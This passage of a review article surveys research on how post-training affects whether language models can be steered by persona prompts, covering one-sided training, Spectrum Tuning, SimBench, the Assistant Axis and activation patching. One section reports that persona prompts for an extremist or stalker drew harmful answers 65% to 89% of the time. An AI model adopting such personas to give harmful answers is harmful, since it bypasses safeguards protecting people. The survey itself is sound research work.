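| 0 (base model) | 50% | 95% |
| 3 | 5% | 50% |
| 6 | 0.2% | 5% |

The instruction multiplies the odds by 20 in every row, so the persona has as much influence on the odds as before, but the default has moved so far that this is no longer enough. A more forceful instruction, one that gave the opposing view odds of 400 to 1 in the base model, would bring that view's probability back to 95% in the second row.

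The example also shows why a model can be equally susceptible in two cases but more steerable in one. In both of the first two rows, the instruction raises the probability of the opposing view by 45 percentage points, so the model is equally susceptible. It is less steerable in the second row because it expresses the requested view only half the time.

This formula is an idealisation. It treats each prompt separately and assumes training reaches the optimum, while real training adjusts parameters that all prompts share and usually stops earlier. Real training may also affect prompts unlike any in the training data. The assumption that the reward ignores the instruction matters even more. If the people or models that compare answers rate those that follow the instruction higher, the same reward gap favours the opposing view and raises its odds from 20:1 to about 400:1.

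Real post-training seems to do more than move the default. Zhou and colleagues found that the effect of personas on the log odds could become several times larger after post-training, or somewhat smaller. If the reward ignored personas, that effect would stay the same, as it does in the example.

### Training models toward one side

In a paper from October 2026, Dierking and colleagues tested the effect of one-sided training on three real models, GPT-4.1 mini (2025), Llama-3.1 (2024) and Google's Gemma-4 (2026). The questions came from CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday dilemmas written by GPT-4 and checked by research students. Each question has two reasonable answers, one for each end of a cultural dimension. The six dimensions come from the work of Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist. One question is whether to defend your view or defer to a team leader's experience when the two of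 you disagree. Another is whether to fix a trip's itinerary in advance or leave the plans open.

For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of the model toward each end, making 12 copies per model. Training toward both ends cancels out any initial lean in the model. They used 1,417 questions for training and 1,536 others for testing. The test set included every question about work or family, so the models saw neither topic in training.

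Each steerability prompt stated one end of the dimension as a principle, such as putting individual autonomy first, and told the model to follow it without exception. A question counted as steerable only if the model gave the matching answer when prompted with each end. The prompts didn't describe a person and told the model not to assume a demographic identity, so they were much more direct than a typical persona prompt, which leaves the model to work out what the person would think.

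In the main experiment, the researchers used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers, and always took those answers from the chosen side. The table shows the averages for Llama-3.1, and its last column describes a later repair.

| Measure on test questions | Before training | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
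| Follows instructions for both sides | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises the answers for both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Written answers' fit to the instruction (1 to 7) | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

After one-sided training, Llama chose the trained side almost every time, whichever principle the prompt asked it to follow. Steerability was also about 1% on the unseen topics of work and family, so the models had learned to favour a general value and not just particular answers. Steerability had already fallen to 27% after 48 of more than 1,300 training updates. Default collapse and steerability loss also appeared in GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma-4.

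These figures come from comparing the probabilities of the letters A and B, and some of the trained copies had almost stopped giving either letter as an answer. But steerability was just as low in the six copies of Llama that still put at least 80% of their probability on the two letters, so this doesn't explain the result.

The models lost much less steerability when they answered in their own words. Another language model rated these answers from 1 to 7, where 7 meant full agreement with the requested view and 4 meant a balanced answer. When the prompt asked for the view opposed to training, the average fell from 6.28 to 5.12. The answers still leaned toward the requested view, although the same models almost never picked it from two options. GPT-4.1 mini's written answers became harder to steer only near the end of the training. A multiple-choice test can therefore make a model look far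 less steerable than it is in conversation.

### How the amount of pressure matters

The researchers also trained GPT-4.1 mini with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. At the weakest pressure (β = 0.5), the model's default collapsed almost completely onto one view, but steerability stayed above 80%. This is good evidence that a model can have a strong default and still be steerable. At β = 20, steerability fell below 25%, which fits the formula's prediction that more pressure makes the opposing view harder to reach.

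The results for reinforcement learning on Llama-3.1 fit the formula less well. Models under stronger pressure lost multiple-choice steerability faster, but their written answers remained the easiest to steer. Written answers averaged 5.38 at a β of 1,000 and 4.31 at a β of 10. Under weak pressure, the default often stayed on the side the original model had preferred, but steerability still declined during training.

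One possible reason is that this training's penalty for moving away from the original model compared only the relative probabilities of the two permitted answers, so it didn't stop the probability of all other text from changing. After training at a β of 10, the models gave the letters A and B a combined probability of 13%. Part of the loss may therefore be general damage from narrow training, and a penalty that covers everything the model writes might prevent some of it.

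Reinforcement learning can produce a one-sided default even when the preference data is divided. Dierking and colleagues repeated the training with data in which 25% of the labels favoured the opposing side. At the strongest pressure, the models chose the majority side on 93% of questions, compared with 92% when the labels were unanimous. The reward model, which learns to predict people's preferences, had scored the majority's answer higher on most questions. With a 55–45 split, the models chose the majority side on 70% of questions, still well above the 55% of labels that favoured it.

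### Can't or won't?

A model that doesn't give a requested view may be unable to identify the answer that expresses it, or may identify that answer but still not give it. Dierking and colleagues separated these failures with a recognition test. They showed the model a principle, a question and two answers, and asked which answer better fitted the principle, regardless of the model's own preference. As with steering, a question counted only if the model was right for both sides.

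On most questions where steering failed, the model also failed to identify the persona's answer. Only a small share of the failures came from the model refusing to give an answer it could identify. A safety rule against expressing a view shouldn't prevent a model from identifying it, so this is not the pattern we would expect if such a rule were causing the failures.

Recognition may fail so often because the models carry a habit from training into the recognition test. Training and the test both present a dilemma with two answers, and in training the models always had to choose the same side. A model that guessed independently each time would be right for both sides on about 25% of questions, but Llama managed only 11%, which suggests that it often picked the trained side regardless of the principle. If so, the models may still understand the opposing view. Their written answers support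 this, because they could still argue for a view that they no longer picked out in the test.

To restore steerability, the researchers then trained the collapsed Llama models only on correctly answered recognition questions, with no instruction to adopt a view. Steerability rose from 0.9% to 95% after a small number of updates, and 90% of the default answers stayed on the trained side. This fast recovery suggests that one-sided training had mostly blocked access to the opposing view without erasing it.

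The repair doesn't prove that poor recognition caused the loss of steerability. Choosing the answer that fits a principle is almost the same task as following that principle, and the two prompts had similar wording, so the recognition questions may just have taught the models to start reading the principle again. The repair also failed in some of the 12 copies, which the averages don't show. One copy chose the trained side on only 35% of questions, and another gave a usable written answer only 21% of the time.

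A smaller experiment with real survey questions gives another reason to doubt that poor recognition is the main cause of poor steering. The two sides were the majority positions of very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans in the United States, which makes the test more like steering with a demographic persona. One-sided training lowered steerability from 46% to 31%, even though recognition rose from 13% to 33%. Recognition training did help here too, raising steerability to 66%.

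Developers might also prevent the default from collapsing. The paper proposes a penalty for straying from a chosen mix of views. Suppose the target is an even split and the reward gap times η equals 1, where η is larger when the penalty is weaker. As β grows, the odds of the favoured view then level off at exp(1), or about 2.7 to 1, while under the ordinary formula they grow without limit. In two trial runs, the mix of views moved closer to the target, but the trials didn't test whether the models stayed steerable.

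### Released models before and after instruction tuning

Ordinary post-training isn't deliberately one-sided, so its effects may be weaker. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B on more than 90 tasks. In many of these, the prompt describes the task and gives several answers from one person, and the model has to predict that person's next answer. For example, the prompt might include up to 21 of someone's replies to the World Values Survey. These prompts give the model far more information about a person than a short persona description does.

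The instruction-tuned version was significantly less accurate in 35 of 76 comparisons and significantly more accurate in 7. Two of those 7 involved predicting which chatbot answer a person would prefer, which is close to what such models learn in training. Tuning didn't make the models worse at using examples in general, since it raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2 on standard tests of ability, where the examples mainly show what the task is.

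The loss of accuracy was often small. On the World Values Survey, accuracy fell by 1.7 percentage points for Gemma, 0.5 for Qwen and 2.2 for Llama. Across the five held-out multiple-choice tasks, the tuned versions were on average only about 1% less accurate in relative terms. But their probabilities were much worse. Their log loss, which heavily penalises low probabilities for the true answer, was more than twice as high. On the World Values Survey, the typical gap between Gemma's confidence and its accuracy rose from 1.5 percentage points to 22.

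Most of the harm in these tests was overconfidence. Overconfidence can still make a model harder to steer, because a persona is less likely to change an answer to which the model assigns a probability near 1.

Sorensen and colleagues developed a remedy, also called Spectrum Tuning. They train a pretrained model on sequences that each contain a description followed by many answers from the same source, such as one person or one random process. The answers appear in random order, and the training scores the model only on how well it predicts them. To score well, the model has to spread its probability over the plausible answers at first, rather than always give the same popular one, and then adjust as it sees more answers.

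On new tasks, the resulting models were about as accurate as the pretrained ones in 10 of 15 comparisons, more accurate in 3 and less accurate in 2. Their log loss was lower in 14 of the 15. They matched the spread of people's answers better than the pretrained models did in 10 of 21 comparisons and worse in one.

Models trained with this remedy do worse than instruction-tuned ones on standard tests of ability and at following precise requests. But the same training also worked on models that were already instruction-tuned, bringing them to the same average match with people's answers, with accuracy at least as good. As with the recognition training, this suggests that ordinary post-training hides much of the ability to represent other views rather than destroying it.

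### What post-training adds

Pretrained models aren't a good alternative to tuned ones for persona prompts, because they often don't follow the instruction. When Sorensen and colleagues gave pretrained models a task description without examples, fewer than 20% of the outputs were valid, compared with more than 70% for the tuned versions. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained models assigned only about half of the total probability to the permitted answers, and the rest to other continuations of the text.

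Hu and Collier found something similar in one test, which asked models to predict annotators' judgements of irony. Llama-2-70b without chat tuning agreed with the annotators no better than chance, whether or not the prompt included their profiles. The chat version's agreement rose from 0.05 to 0.14 with the profiles. Preference-tuned models also did best in Hu and Collier's simulation of an American election survey.

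A much larger comparison found the same advantage. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, tested 45 models on 20 datasets of human answers to surveys, moral dilemmas, economic choices and other questions. Their score compares the model's distribution of answers with people's:

S = 100 × (1 − distance between model and people / distance between an even spread and people)

A model scores 100 if its answers match people's perfectly and 0 if they match no better than an even spread over the answers. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, scored 40.8, while the best pretrained model scored 15.9. Instruction tuning raised the score of Qwen2.5-72B from 13.3 to 27.6. It generally helped models with more than about 10 billion parameters, but some smaller ones did worse after tuning. The instruction-tuned OLMo-2-7B scored −21.4.

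Across 13 pairs of models, tuning helped most on questions with a strong consensus, where it improved the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank as people's answers became more varied, and on the most divided questions the pretrained models did better. For a question with two answers, tuning stops helping when people split roughly 76 to 24. Researchers often use persona prompts for the kind of question on which tuning doesn't help.

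Hu and colleagues estimated that tuning lowered the SimBench score by 1.7 points by making models spread their probability over fewer answers, and raised it by 6.5 points in other ways, probably by making them better at following instructions. The analysis can't confirm that explanation for the gain, because the researchers read the pretrained models' probabilities directly but asked the tuned models to state what percentage of people would choose each answer.

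This difference in method may also explain why tuned models look so much better in SimBench than in the study by Sorensen and colleagues, who read the probabilities of both kinds of model. When Hu and colleagues compared the two methods on tuned models, stated percentages came much closer to people's answers than probabilities did. A model may therefore be able to describe disagreement among people that its own answers don't reflect. Most persona studies ask the model for an answer rather than percentages, so the less favourable results from Sorensen and colleagues probably apply to them more directly.

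### How training can do both

Under the reward formula, the same training can make a model better at following instructions and make some views harder for it to express. If the training data contain many requests to write as a pirate or a sports commentator, and people prefer the answers that comply, the reward depends on the instruction and the model learns to follow such requests more reliably. If the same data contain many questions about how to treat colleagues, with no persona in the prompt, and people nearly always prefer cooperative answers to competitive ones, the model also learns a strong preference for cooperation. If a user later asks it to play a ruthless salesman, the two lessons conflict, and the result depends on which one training reinforced more in similar situations.

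*Context-Parametric Inversion* (Goyal, Baek and colleagues, 2025), cited by Dierking and colleagues, tested how models respond to information in the prompt that contradicts facts they have memorised. As instruction tuning went on, the models at first relied more on the information in the prompt, then less. If models respond to persona instructions the same way, a lightly tuned model might be easier to steer than either the pretrained or the fully tuned version.

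### Why this doesn't yet explain the commercial families

The experiments don't show that a family such as GPT-OSS, whose hate speech labels hardly changed with the persona, had more one-sided training than Mistral or Qwen. Dierking and colleagues state that their set-up isn't meant to characterise deployed models, whose post-training combines many goals. A developer may reward a particular view on some prompts and accurate role-play on others, and outsiders rarely know the proportions.

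Before the experiments, GPT-4.1 mini had already been through OpenAI's full post-training, including any safety tuning, and it was still highly steerable toward both ends of the cultural dimensions. This counts against the simple explanation that post-training in general makes models harder to steer. Commercial post-training evidently doesn't have to remove this ability, at least when the instruction is forceful and the subject is fairly neutral. Steerability fell steeply only after further training on a single dimension, with the same side correct every time. Each setting had just one training run, so the experiments don't show how much the results would vary across repeated runs.

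A direct test would compare the same commercial model before and after post-training, but developers of closed models seldom release the earlier version. Even for open models, there is no common scale for the strength of post-training. A β of 20 in DPO isn't equivalent to a β of 20 in reinforcement learning, and neither can be compared with a number of fine-tuning updates.

One-sided training should also make a model resist mainly the personas that oppose the trained side, rather than personas in general. In Llama's written answers, instructions to take the trained side worked as well as before, while instructions to take the opposing side lost much of their effect. If one-sided training explained the differences between families, a resistant model would follow some personas easily and resist those with the opposite views. Neither Costa and colleagues' susceptibility scores nor Beck and colleagues'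 counts of changed labels would show this asymmetry, because the scores average over 100 personas and the counts ignore the direction of change.

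## What differs inside the models?

With open models, researchers can examine the computation behind an answer. They have found that models from different families represent roles and demographic groups in similar ways. In the one model where a researcher traced a demographic persona through to the answer, very little of its influence reached the answer. This work helps show where a persona loses its influence, but it doesn't yet explain why personas steer some model families more than others.

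### Activations and directions

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it represents every word, or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers called an activation. Mistral-7B, an open model from 2023, has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per word. Each layer adjusts the numbers by adding to them, and the model uses the final numbers to calculate the probability of each possible next word.

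To find the direction that corresponds to a role, researchers have a model answer questions in and out of the role, average the activations in each case, and subtract one average from the other. Suppose activations had only two numbers, and averaged (4, 1) when a model answered as an assistant and (1, 5) when it answered as a pirate. The direction from pirate to assistant would be (3, −4). To place a new answer along it, we multiply each number in the answer's activation by the matching number in the direction, add the products, and divide by the direction's length, which is 5. The assistant average then scores 1.6 and the pirate average −3.4. An answer with an activation of (3, 3) scores −0.6, slightly closer to the assistant average.

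A direction found this way could be a by-product with no influence on what the model writes. Researchers check this by steering. They add a multiple of the direction to the model's activations while it writes and see whether its behaviour changes.

### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) applied this method to three models from 2024 and 2025, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote five instructions for each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and asked each model 240 questions under each instruction, for 1,200 answers per role. Another language model judged whether each answer played the role fully, played it partly while still identifying as an AI, or didn't play it. For each role, the researchers averaged the activations from full and partial performances separately and kept only averages based on at least ten answers.

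They then looked for the directions along which these averages varied most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The roles' positions along it were nearly the same across the three models, with correlations above 0.92. Each model's default character, which it uses when nobody assigns it a role, lay very near the consultants' end. The Assistant Axis is the average activation of this default character minus the average of all fully played roles.

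The researchers assigned the models 50 roles close to their default identity, such as lawyer and debugger, and asked questions like "What is your name?" to see how readily they gave up that identity. Without steering, Qwen usually kept its own identity. When told to be a debugger, it said it was Qwen, a language model. Gemma might call itself "Judge LawBot" while explaining that it was an AI. Llama often took on a human identity straight away, such as a strategic planner named Ethan Thompson, though it tended to admit to role-playing when asked directly.

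| | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual identity in an assistant-like role | An AI, often with a name to suit the role | The AI itself | Often a human |
| Role averages obtained, out of a possible 550 | 448 | 463 | 377 |
| Directions needed to capture 70% of the variation between roles | 4 | 8 | 19 |

Llama's low number of role averages fits its readiness to play along. A model that played every role fully would have only 275 averages, because it would have no partial performances. The last row might mean that Llama distinguishes characters in more ways than the other two models do. The difference could also come from Llama's size, since it is the largest of the three, or from a few unusually large activation values, which can make a model's roles seem to vary in only a few ways.

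Steering away from the assistant end made all three models take on other identities more often, so the axis influences behaviour. Qwen tended to invent a human life, including a birthplace and years of experience, while Gemma usually took on nonhuman characters. With stronger steering, the models often spoke in a mystical, theatrical voice.

A forceful persona prompt can move any of these models. When Lu and colleagues used prompts describing characters likely to help with harmful requests, such as an extremist or a stalker, the models gave harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions without a persona. Steering towards the assistant end lowered the rate, which suggests that the default character and harmlessness overlap inside these models. A model that stays close to its default for reasons unrelated to safety could therefore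 look as if safety tuning were keeping it there.

The type of request also affects where a model's answer falls on the axis. In simulated conversations without a persona prompt, the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next answer's position. Emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature moved the answer away from the assistant end, while technical questions and well-defined tasks kept it there. In one conversation, Qwen played an information broker who dealt in insider trading. After several requests for ordinary explanations, its activations returned to the assistant range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the runs. Luz de Araujo and colleagues similarly found that characters faded during ordinary requests in long conversations.

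The axis measures how far a model is from its default, and two personas can be equally far from that default in different directions. The axis may help explain why a persona prompt changes answers relative to a no-persona baseline, but it has less to do with whether the personas of a 65-year-old woman and a 25-year-old man produce different answers. The 275 roles were also mostly occupations, character types and fantastical beings, not demographic groups.

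### Was the axis there before post-training?

When the researchers fed the tuned Gemma model's answers to its pretrained version, the two models' activations for each role were almost identical, with similarities above 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. Pre-training therefore seems to supply most of this map of characters. But activations also reflect the text a model is reading, and both models processed the same answers, such as verse for the role of a bard. The similarity shows that the pretrained model can tell these kinds of text apart, but not that it would take on the roles as readily as the tuned model.

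Steering pretrained Gemma and Llama models towards the assistant end of the axis made them describe more therapists and consultants, and fewer people with a religious purpose, when they completed sentences such as "My job is to". The helpful character seems to build on human types that the models had already learned, with post-training adding the idea of being an AI.

### Training stages in OLMo-3

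*AntiPaSTO* (Clark, 2026) compared seven versions of OLMo-3-7B from different stages of training. After pre-training, the model splits into two branches. The Instruct branch was trained on conversation, instructions and explicit safety examples, and the Think branch mainly on reasoning problems with checkable answers.

The method changes a model's activations directly instead of changing its prompt. For each version, Clark trained a small adjustment to the model's weights, using 800 pairs of unfinished prompts that differed only in whether they described the model as honest or dishonest. Reversing the adjustment pushes the activations in the opposite direction. He tested whether this changed the model's yes-or-no answers to 1,360 everyday moral dilemmas. The score, a variant of F1 with a maximum of 100, rises with changes in the intended direction and falls with changes in the wrong direction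 or on unrelated questions, such as whether the model prefers blue or red. For comparison, he also told the models to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest person.

| Version | Steering activations | Persona prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Instruct, after supervised fine-tuning | 1.8 | 10.8 |
| Instruct, after DPO | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Instruct, final | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Think, after supervised fine-tuning | 4.2 | 0.0 |
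| Think, after DPO | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Think, final | 6.4 | 0.0 |

Clark hypothesizes that safety training installs filters near the output that detect and block attempts to override the model's character, while reasoning training keeps the internal structure flexible. The effects are small. Even in the best version, which scored 6.4, steering changed 14.5% of the honesty answers in the intended direction but also changed 22.5% of the answers to unrelated questions. His results typically have a standard deviation of 5 to 7 points across training runs with different random starts, about as large as the whole range in the table's steering column.

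The pattern doesn't fit the hypothesis very well either. Scores for steering activations fell after DPO in both branches, including the one that focused on reasoning. The filters are also supposed to explain both why steering activations can work where a prompt fails and why safety training makes activations harder to steer. These explanations are hard to reconcile, because the first assumes that steering acts before the filters do.

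The persona prompts scored above zero at only one stage, after supervised fine-tuning in the Instruct branch. That score is the highest in the table, although Clark describes prompting as having a baseline of about zero. If safety training were the main obstacle, prompts should have worked better in the Think branch, but they scored zero at every stage there. The score counts any net loss as zero, and the prompt did change answers in most of the cases that scored zero. In the final Instruct model, for example, it moved 3.3% of the answers in the intended direction and 8.6% in the wrong one.

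### Does a demographic persona reach the answer?

In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) studied how Mistral-7B represents 169 demographic groups, each defined by two attributes, such as being Asian and Hindu. For each pair of groups with the same kinds of attribute, he measured the distance between their real answers to American opinion surveys and the distance between the model's activations when it processed descriptions of them. A high correlation between the two sets of distances means that groups with similar survey answers also tend to have similar activations.

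The best maps came from single attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from earlier words to later ones. The table gives the map correlations in Mistral-7B and in Qwen3-8B before post-training. The last column shows how far Mistral's predicted answers moved towards a second group's real answers when the prompt described that group instead of the first.

| Attributes | Map, Mistral-7B | Map, Qwen3-8B | Shift in Mistral's answers |
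|---|---|---|---|
| Education and income | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.0194 |
| Age and party | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.0165 |
| Race and party | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.0032 |
| Religion and party | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.0020 |
| Race and ideology | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.0176 |
| Race and religion | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.0026 |

In a separate test, replacing the whole identity barely changed the predictions. They moved by about 0.004 on average, which is about 1% of their total distance from the real answers (about 0.37). On one question, people aged 18 to 29 differed from those aged 50 to 64 by 11 percentage points, but the model's predictions for the two groups differed by only 1.7 points. An instruction-tuned Mistral responded a little more, and its predictions moved by 3.9% of their total distance from the real answers.

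A better map didn't mean a larger shift. Religion and party had a reasonably good map but the smallest shift, while race and ideology had one of the worst maps and the second-largest shift.

Robbani then used activation patching, which copies activations from a run with one persona into a run with another. If the answer moves towards the first persona's, the copied activations must influence it. He copied the output of all 32 attention heads in one layer at a time. Only one result remained significant after correction for the number of tests. For race and ideology, copying at layer 11 produced 42% of the shift that came from changing the whole description. Yet the best map for race and religion came from layer 28 of 32. Identity information therefore seems to persist through most of the model with little effect on the answer, although patching one layer at a time would miss an effect that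 depends on several layers together.

The map may also be too coarse to help with single questions. A simple predictor trained on the activations came 22% to 30% closer to the survey results than the model's own answers did. But averaging other groups' real answers to the same question came closer still. The predictor had mostly learned how people in general answer each question. Both its predictions and the model's own answers barely captured how the groups ranked on any one question.

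*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* found similarly small effects on questions with correct answers.

The prompts in the 2025 paper differed only in the persona, which was one of 16 identities. When the persona was a student described in negative terms, the probability of the correct answer was only 0.0027 lower than with the basic prompt, though the difference was statistically significant.

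### When a cue does get through

Demographic information can have a larger effect when it comes from the user. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested this with hints, such as a mention of Kwanzaa, instead of persona prompts. They wrote 50 sets of matched conversations with and without such hints and gave them to five instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Phi families. Each conversation ended with a request for five film recommendations.

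Hints that the user was Black or a child shifted the recommendations in every model. The more a hint changed the activations in a given conversation, the more the recommendations tended to change, with correlations as high as 0.87. Removing the direction associated with a hint often reduced its effect, so in these cases the change inside the model did affect the recommendations. The effect may have been larger than in Robbani's test because five open-ended recommendations can vary more than the answer to a survey question, and because each conversation contained several hints.

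Combining hints about two attributes, such as race and gender, changed the activations by roughly the sum of the separate changes, but shifted the recommendations 28% to 38% less than the sum of the separate shifts. If persona prompts work the same way, a persona with three attributes will have less effect than the sum of the three attributes' separate effects.

Of the nine kinds of hint, seven had a significant effect in each of Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, six in Mistral-7B and four in Qwen3-8B. The two Qwen models differed from each other as much as any two models from different families did.

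*Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) compares which individual units in a model are most active while it writes an answer with and without a demographic persona. If the most active units differ, the persona changed the computation, but showing that those units changed the answer would take an intervention such as patching.

### Explaining the difference between families

An internal measurement would help explain why personas affect one model family more than another if it differed between them in the right way and changing it also changed their response to personas. How easily researchers can steer a model's activations doesn't meet the first condition. In Clark's best runs, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B responded about equally to persona prompts, scoring 19.9 and 17.2, but very differently to activation steering, scoring 9.4 and 43.9.

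Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B have about equally good internal maps of demographic groups, so knowledge of these groups doesn't look like the main difference between them either. They may differ in how much their answers depend on the maps, but Robbani ran the patching experiments only on Mistral. He also found that training Qwen further on a large dataset of human behaviour barely changed its map or the accuracy of its answers.

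The Assistant Axis comes closest to an explanation, because pushing Qwen along this axis made it stop identifying as an AI, which Llama often does without a push. However, an answer's position on the axis partly measures how much it sounds like an assistant's. Lu and colleagues tested the push with questions about names and origins, so we don't know whether it would also make Qwen's hate speech labels follow a persona more closely. Even if it did, we still wouldn't know which part of their training made Llama and Qwen respond so differently to the same role.
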